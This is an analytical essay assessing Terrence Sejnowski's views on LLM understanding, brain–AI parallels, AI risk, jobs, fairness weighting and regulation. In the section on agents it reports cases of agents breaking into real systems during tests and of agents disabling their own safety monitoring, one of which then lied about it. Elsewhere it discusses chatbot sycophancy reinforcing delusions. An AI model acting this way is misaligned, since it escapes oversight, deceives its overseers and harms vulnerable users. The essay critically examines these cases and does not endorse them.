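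Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did something similar with Claude, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated a representation of Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, it answered Sacramento. They also found that Claude chose rhyming words before writing the lines that led up to them. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these may have been the easier ones.

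There is also good evidence on the other side. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. The network gave nearly perfect directions, but its answers implied a street map with roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

The phrase "without any reference to meaning" is therefore too strong. LLMs represent some of what their sentences are about and use these representations to answer. The octopus also had much less information than an LLM, whose training text describes bears and sticks at length. Good next-word prediction encourages a model to represent meaning but doesn't guarantee that it will, since the taxi network made excellent predictions from a bad map.

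### A word like "phlogiston"

Sejnowski thinks much of this dispute is about words. "We don't understand what 'understanding' is," he told Young (2024) in *What Can AI Chatbots Teach Us About How Humans Learn?*. Dictionaries define such words with other words, which are defined with still more words. Even "attention", the subject of hundreds of experiments, turned out to cover several things, because different experiments probed different parts of the brain.

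He compares these terms to phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning released until oxygen explained fire better. He also compares them to "force" and "energy", which were vague until physicists defined them mathematically in the 17th century. Phlogiston didn't exist, so the question of how much of it a log contains has no answer, but people who argued about force before Newton were often arguing about something real. Sejnowski seems to expect "understanding" to get a mathematical definition as force did, since he hopes that studying LLMs will lead to a mathematical theory of intelligence.

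Part of the disagreement is still over definitions. Bender could accept every result about Texas and Othello and still say that meaning requires contact with the world. But whether a model can still give correct directions when a street is closed doesn't depend on anyone's definition, and it matters to people who rely on them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that questions about what AI systems understand also arise when people evaluate their safety.

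### Understanding without an inner life

Sejnowski is less cautious elsewhere. In CXOTalk's *AI, Deep Learning, and the Future of Work*, he said that a model has to represent the meaning of a sentence to understand it "just the way you do it". Soon afterwards he said that LLMs "don't think the way humans think". He also said that ChatGPT has no internal life and "goes blank" when the user stops typing.

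Most of this is consistent if understanding and thinking are different things. By thinking he means activity that continues without any input, such as planning or remembering, and a system could understand a sentence without doing any of that. But "just the way you do it" conflicts with what he told Young, that nobody knows how a brain understands anything. Lindsey and colleagues also found a clear difference between how Claude and people do arithmetic. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

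The claim that LLMs don't think is also outdated. Many models now write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) can work for hours between user messages. In the same interview, Sejnowski welcomed the training behind these chains, which he said had raised performance on mathematical problems from 20% to 80%. But he said self-generated activity was "probably decades out". He is right that agents have no idle thoughts, because they still work on tasks somebody gave them and stop when they finish.

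That a language model goes blank between conversations is weak evidence about whether it is conscious. A patient under general anaesthetic may experience nothing, but that doesn't tell us whether they are conscious when awake. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* offers a better argument for doubt. Most theories tie consciousness to activity that flows continuously through time, while a digital computer moves in steps that an engineer can slow down. If a supposedly conscious program ran at one step per year, would it spend the year stuck in a single feeling? A mind that slowed down evenly would have no way to notice, though, so this may seem odd only to people watching from outside.

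### The transformer and the basal ganglia

In 2022 Sejnowski listed seven things LLMs would need for what he calls artificial general autonomy, meaning the ability to set goals, keep learning and survive in the world unaided. He based the list on comparing brains with the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs.

A transformer produces one word, adds it to the input and runs again to produce the next. In the brain, the cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath it, which send signals back. This loop produces sequences of movements, and Sejnowski thinks similar loops produce sequences of words and thoughts. The basal ganglia also learn which actions lead to reward and make practised sequences, such as a tennis serve, automatic.

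He suggests that the basal ganglia might even do the job of attention, the step in which a transformer works out how much each word matters to each other word. The network computes a list of numbers q for the word it is processing and a list kᵢ for each word it might draw on. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of attention that word i receives is

aᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

For "bank" in "the river bank", let q be (1, 2), and let the vectors for "river" and "the" be (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their dot products with q are 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and 1×1 + 2×0 = 1. If these were the only two words, "river" would get 95% of the attention and "the" 5%, which helps the network pick the right meaning of "bank".

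The Transmitter objects that neurons would struggle to compute attention. Attention multiplies two signals, the query and the key, which both change with the sentence, whereas a connection in most neural networks multiplies one signal by a stored weight. A transformer also has no internal activity that unfolds in time, so ChatGPT can't wait ten seconds before answering unless it uses another program as a clock.

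The two loops resemble each other only slightly. Any program that writes by adding to its own output has a loop like the transformer's, including the simple table of word pairs. The basal ganglia choose among actions by their learned value, and nothing in the transformer's loop does that.

### Seven missing parts

Sejnowski proposed to fill this gap with **goals**, the first item on his list. Developers would add reinforcement learning to the loop, as the basal ganglia do with dopamine. They have since done much of this. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025) reports that rewarding correct answers raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. But developers chose the rewards, and users still supply the tasks. Sejnowski also meant the several hundred brain areas that regulate functions such as energy, sleep and stress, and so give an animal its own reasons to act. LLMs have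 no counterpart to these areas, and it is doubtful that anyone should want them to have one.

Sejnowski looks to the hippocampus for **long-term memory**, since people can't form lasting new memories without it. LLMs in 2022 had a similar limitation and began each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Memory and New Controls for ChatGPT* announced in April 2025 that the chatbot could draw on all of a user's past conversations. This is more like consulting a diary than forming new memories, because the model's weights don't change. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) got a model to write its own training material and update its weights, but it became worse at earlier tasks as it learned new ones.

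**Continuity** means keeping track of a long dialogue. Sejnowski notes that human working memory uses slow chemical changes inside neurons as well as electrical activity, and suggests giving networks a similar range of timescales. Developers have mostly let the model reread a longer input instead, which has worked well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the best model of early 2025 could finish, half the time, software tasks that took skilled people about 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and later models can complete much longer tasks.

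LLMs have also acquired **senses**, at least for recorded material. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes a model that takes in text, images, sound and up to three hours of video. The **body** is further behind. Eye On A.I.'s *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* (2026) recounts how Sejnowski silenced a room of MIT researchers in the 1980s by pointing out that a fly with 100,000 neurons can fly, feed itself and reproduce, while a $100 million supercomputer cannot. He attributes animals' graceful movement to distributed control, in which many circuits share the work of coordinating joints and muscles. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from their training data, which is impressive for a robot but still well short of what a fly can do.

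His sixth requirement is **independence from curated data** and from the programmers who tend the model. He points to the brain systems that keep animals alive in uncertain surroundings but doesn't name any. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model invent its own programming problems and learn from whether its solutions ran correctly. The model needed no problems written by people, but it had already trained on a great deal of human text.

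The last is a **long development**. Human brains mature over many years, with the sensory areas of the cortex first and the prefrontal cortex last, and Sejnowski suggests that AI may need a longer "childhood" to acquire human values. Training now comes in stages. Team OLMo's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, describes a model trained on general web text and then on a smaller, better selection. But the network itself doesn't mature, and imitating childhood has so far brought little benefit. Warstadt and colleagues' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) compared models trained on about as much language as a child hears, and reported that ordering the material from easy to hard mostly didn't help.

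### Does AI need the brain?

Sejnowski's list correctly forecast much of what developers would work on, but they added most of the missing abilities without copying the brain. They gave models memory by saving text, and continuity by letting them take longer inputs. Reinforcement learning is Sejnowski's best example of AI learning from the brain, though he and his allies sometimes claim too much even there. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) traces the transformer's attention to a principle of the cortex, but The Transmitter says it isn't what most neuroscientists mean by attention.

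Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* argues for letting AI and neuroscience develop separately. It notes that backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and that imitating a single biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. In the article, the historian Matthew Cobb says that AI algorithms "do not understand anything", while even a maggot knows things about the world. A maggot does experience being stretched more directly than any chatbot. But Cobb's standard would make knowledge depend on how a system acquired it. The article also reports that the MIT neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko's work found that artificial networks and human brains can process sentences in similar ways.

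Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, goes further and suggests that transformers may be unrecognized models of the brain, partly because nothing else performs so well at language and reasoning. Performance alone is poor evidence for this, since a pocket calculator outperforms people at long division without working like a brain. Fedorenko's comparisons are the right sort of test.

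David Sussillo, a neuroscientist who has worked at Google and Meta, shares some of both views. The description of his podcast interview *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me* summarises the "bitter lesson" that large amounts of data beat every clever algorithm. The phrase comes from Richard Sutton, whose temporal difference learning is Sejnowski's favourite example of an algorithm shared with the brain. Sussillo also worries that the industry has locked itself into LLMs and the chips that suit them, which may limit how far AI can go. He was interviewed for The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), which suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still teach AI something in the long term.

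The connection between neuroscience and AI is growing, according to a citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), but The Transmitter also calls it "narrow and tool-heavy". Sejnowski's "virtuous circle" between the two fields is so far rather lopsided. The brain may be most useful to engineers where they have made the least progress, in learning continually without forgetting and in controlling a body on the 20 watts a brain uses.

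## Sejnowski on the risks of AI and how to regulate it

Sejnowski wants researchers to give AI goals, lasting memory and a body, which would make it more capable but also harder to control. He is fairly relaxed about the danger. In October 2024, the month *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* came out, he asked in his newsletter, *Brains and AI*, whether AI is an existential threat, meaning one that could wipe out humanity. The next month he posted "How to Regulate AI?", subtitled "Balance Risks and Benefits". The notes to his Eye On A.I. interview, released in May 2026, sum up his view of ChatGPT as "not a threat to humanity".

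### Superintelligence and the case against a pause

He gives his reasons in the 2024 book. An excerpt published by Built In, *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), describes a study in which 15 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters" estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about things like elections and wars. The experts' estimates were almost ten times as high, and the experts didn't change them after learning what the superforecasters thought. Sejnowski replies that guesses made without data reflect only what people already believed.

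He credits the study to The Economist, but the Forecasting Research Institute ran it. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports a median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 of 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 30 million lives (0.0038 × 8 billion). A lack of data is also a reason to be unsure about the risk, not to think it small.

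Sejnowski thinks that planning for the worst case is "probably a good idea". But he sees no need for a moratorium, because people can think about the dangers while research continues and nobody predicts an evil superintelligence "in the next six months". He is presumably replying to the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. If so, he misses the point, because the signatories wanted time to write safety rules before the next systems arrived, however far off superintelligence was.

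His other, better argument is that if researchers in the western hemisphere stopped, those elsewhere would carry on. He expects AI to matter in war, so a country that paused alone might lose a military advantage without making anyone safer. But in 2025 he told the Salk Institute that countries need treaties on technologies like AI. A treaty could include a joint pause, and the fear that others will carry on is a good reason to want one.

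He also argues that if people found a way to control nuclear weapons, they should be able to live with AI. But nuclear weapons need scarce materials that inspectors can track, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, as saying that scientists who see something "technically sweet" build it first and argue about it afterwards. Sejnowski offers this as guidance from history, but it describes what supporters of a pause want to prevent.

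### Where Hinton disagrees

Hinton, his co-inventor, is far more worried. Fortune (2023) reported that he had left Google to speak about the dangers, after he "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He has signed a petition for a moratorium, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*. In an event transcript published by Pekingnology, a questioner puts Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Hinton told a Geneva conference that AI needs strict regulation and that it is unclear whether people can coexist with superintelligence (Digital Journal, 2026). The worry is now shared much more widely. In September, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, described fears of extinction as surging over the past week.

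Sejnowski and Hinton disagree less about current AI than this suggests. Around the time of the 2024 book, Sejnowski told CXOTalk that AI is "in some way already super intelligent" because it can absorb more knowledge than any person, but he regards it as a tool. Hinton, quoted by Fortune, distinguishes the misuse of AI by bad actors from "the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". Sejnowski's comparisons with nuclear weapons and the internet address only misuse, because those technologies have no plans of their own.

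In *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton challenges people to name a case in which a smarter thing "has been controlled by a dumber one". There are some, such as governments controlling physicists who are much cleverer than their ministers. But the physicists are few, depend on the same society as everyone else and can't copy themselves, so this is weak evidence that people could control a superintelligence.

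Sejnowski and Hinton disagree most about timing. Hinton expects beings much smarter than people soon (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Sejnowski thought that models with thoughts of their own were probably decades away. Someone who expects to have decades can sensibly deal with problems as they come up. The rapid progress since then in mathematics and in agents that work for hours favours Hinton's timetable.

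Sejnowski and Hinton seem closer in their values. Both want AI to benefit people, and both want rules for it. They also both compare AI and people to parent and child, but Sejnowski would treat an LLM "like a child" and use reinforcement learning throughout its life to teach it human values, while Hinton wants AI to have "maternal instincts" toward people.

### Agents without agendas

Sejnowski assumed in his 2022 paper that LLMs have no agendas of their own, and he later told CXOTalk that neural networks lack "intrinsic goals", so people have to supply the goals. This was a fair description of GPT-3, which only continued text, but agents can do far more with a goal someone gives them.

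In 2026 several AI companies disclosed cases in which agents did things nobody had asked for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

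None of this shows that the models had agendas. In the security tests, people had set the task, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Sejnowski's premise may therefore still be true, but it offers little protection. The harm came from the steps the models took to complete their tasks, and an agent that will do almost anything to finish an assigned job can be dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. Sejnowski also listed goals first among the things LLMs still need, so he can't assume that future systems will be safe because they lack them.

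### Skin lesions and jobs

"In the short run, you're not going to lose your job," Sejnowski told CXOTalk. He expects jobs to change as people learn to use AI, and recommends free online courses, including one of his own. His favourite evidence is a study of skin lesions, which he said had appeared in *Nature*. The AI and a panel of experts each got about 90% right, but doctors who used the AI got 98%. In the 2025 Salk Institute interview, he gave the starting figure as 92% and called the fall in errors from 8% to 2% an improvement of "400%", though it is a reduction of 75%.

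The 98% result does not appear in the famous *Nature* paper on this subject, *Dermatologist-level Classification of Skin Cancer with Deep Neural Networks* (Esteva et al., 2017). The researchers trained a network on 129,450 images. It sorted lesions into three broad classes with 72% accuracy, compared with 66% for two dermatologists. The researchers did not test doctors who used the network.

Sejnowski may be mixing it up with *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang et al., 2016), which reports scores of 0.925 for a network, 0.966 for a pathologist and 0.995 for the two combined. These scores measure how reliably cancerous slides rank above healthy ones, not the percentage of correct diagnoses. The researchers also combined the two sets of judgments afterwards, so the pathologist never worked with the network.

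His figures would be surprisingly good even if the doctor and the AI made unrelated mistakes. Suppose each is right 92% of the time about whether a lesion is cancerous. Then:

- Both are right in 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6% of cases.
- Both are wrong in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6%.
- They disagree in the remaining 14.7% (the figures are rounded).

To reach 98%, the doctor must choose correctly in about 91% of the disagreements (13.4 of those 14.7 percentage points). Sejnowski explains the result by saying that the AI has seen more rare conditions, while the doctor knows the common ones better. That would help the doctor decide when to trust the AI, but probably not well enough to be right 91% of the time.

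*Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) did test the partnership. With the AI's help, clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77%, which cut their errors by a little over a third. When the AI was wrong, it misled even experts. So Sejnowski is right that the partnership can work, but he exaggerates how well.

Sejnowski told the Salk Institute that in 2017 he had predicted jobs would change but not disappear. For doctors, this has held up better than Hinton's 2016 advice that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But doctors are a poor guide to other workers, because the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and a junior copywriter has no such legal protection.

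His reassurance also applies only to people who already have jobs. A company can keep all its staff and stop hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among experienced workers in the same occupations. Other causes may have contributed, but one would expect this pattern if AI were doing the work that companies used to give to beginners.

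### Decisions nobody can explain

In the 2018 book, Sejnowski wrote that "there is no way to explain how neural networks arrive at" an answer, and that nobody knows how brains do it either. He told CXOTalk that explanations come at different levels. A patient may be satisfied to hear that a pill helps the immune system, while a researcher wants to know about the molecules. He expects the real understanding of networks to come from mathematicians and engineers who trace how information flows through them.

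The comparison with brains is fair up to a point. People often give false reasons for what they do, and patients trust doctors without knowing how their neurons work. But patients have other grounds for that trust, because doctors have passed exams, can lose their licences, and must answer in court when something goes wrong. The comparison therefore suggests that a decision-maker can be trustworthy without being transparent, but only with a lot of supervision.

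Explanations can also reveal mistakes that accuracy scores miss. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recalled a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital's records because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Sending these patients home because of this prediction would have put them in great danger. The team's neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

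### Ninety percent performance, ten percent fairness

Sejnowski's discussion of bias is more specific. He told CXOTalk that face recognition worked better on white faces than on black ones because the training data had many fewer black faces. The first remedy is better data. The second is to make fairness part of the goal and give it a weight, perhaps "90% performance and 10% fairness". As a formula,

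score = 0.9P + 0.1F

where P is performance and F is fairness. He doesn't say how to measure F. One simple choice is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between two groups. The table compares two invented face-recognition systems, where group A supplies 80% of the faces and group B 20%.

| System | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | P | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 78% | 0.940 | 0.80 | 0.926 |
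| 2 | 92% | 90% | 0.916 | 0.98 | 0.922 |

System 1 wins narrowly, although it misidentifies more than a fifth of group B. Raising the weight on fairness from 10% to 12% would make System 2 the winner.

The choice of fairness measure matters as much as the weight given to fairness. If F is instead the smaller error rate divided by the larger, it is 2/22, or 0.09, for System 1 and 8/10, or 0.80, for System 2. With the original weights, the scores become 0.855 and 0.904, so System 2 wins easily. A ten percent weight on fairness therefore means very little until someone chooses a measure. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three reasonable measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once except in special cases.

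In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for the majority can also outweigh almost any harm to the minority. A minimum standard, such as 85% accuracy for every group, would rule out System 1 whatever its overall score. Sejnowski is right that people should make this choice explicitly, but he doesn't say whether it should be made by the company, the government or the people whose faces the system gets wrong.

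He also thinks bias is easier to fix in an LLM than in a person, because people rarely change their minds, whereas with an LLM "we engineered it, we can fix it". He has a good point about testing, since an auditor can give a model the same job application a thousand times and change only the name, which would be impractical with a human manager. But as he emphasizes in his own history of neural networks, engineers design the training and don't choose the individual weights, so when they retrain a biased model, they may not know what else will change. Isaac Sacolick, an audience member, agreed that AI is easier to fix but thought the real issue was which values its developers had built into the training.

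### When the mirror agrees

Sycophancy is a bias that comes from the user. Sejnowski told the Salk Institute in 2025 that ChatGPT starts "feeding you things that you are expecting or you want to hear", which he said might be good or bad. It is clearly bad for someone with a dangerous false belief, because ChatGPT's agreement looks like independent confirmation but only reflects what the user already believes.

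Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour is spying on them, or odds of 1 to 4. A frank adviser might agree 90% of the time if the belief were true and 30% if it were false, so each agreement would triple the odds. A flattering chatbot might agree 95% of the time if the belief were true and 90% if it were false, so each agreement would multiply the odds by only 1.06. After five separate agreements, a user who mistakes the chatbot for a frank adviser will be 98% certain, when the correct figure is about 25%.

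State governments now accuse OpenAI of causing this sort of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

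Sejnowski advises users to tell ChatGPT who it should be, for example the best diagnostician in the world. This may help a doctor who wants the truth, but a deluded user is unlikely to ask for a sceptic. He is also surprisingly enthusiastic about chatbots as therapists. He told CXOTalk that most people in a study preferred an AI psychiatrist to a human one, and that the AI answers objectively and won't judge them. But a chatbot isn't objective if it tells people what they want to hear, and people may prefer it because it does.

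### What the law now requires

Sejnowski told the Salk Institute that governments have to set boundaries for technology, that countries need treaties and that children should learn in school what behaviour is acceptable. He didn't propose a particular rule. Much of what he says about controlling AI concerns engineering, such as a fact-checking layer to catch false statements that an LLM makes up. He likes to compare AI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, whose hardest problem was steering. Better controls helped make flying safe, but so did a 1926 law under which the United States began to license pilots and certify aircraft.

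American states have started to do something similar for AI, though with much lighter requirements. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the new laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

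"Balance risks and benefits" is hard to turn into rules like these, because weighing a risk requires an estimate of its size, and Sejnowski says estimates of the risk from superintelligence are guesses. The states have mostly avoided this problem by requiring developers to disclose what they are doing and what goes wrong. That approach should suit Sejnowski, because incident reports and audits would provide some of the data he says forecasters lack.

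These laws do little to protect a lonely user whose chatbot agrees with everything. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harms its users one at a time would not meet that definition, however many it harmed.
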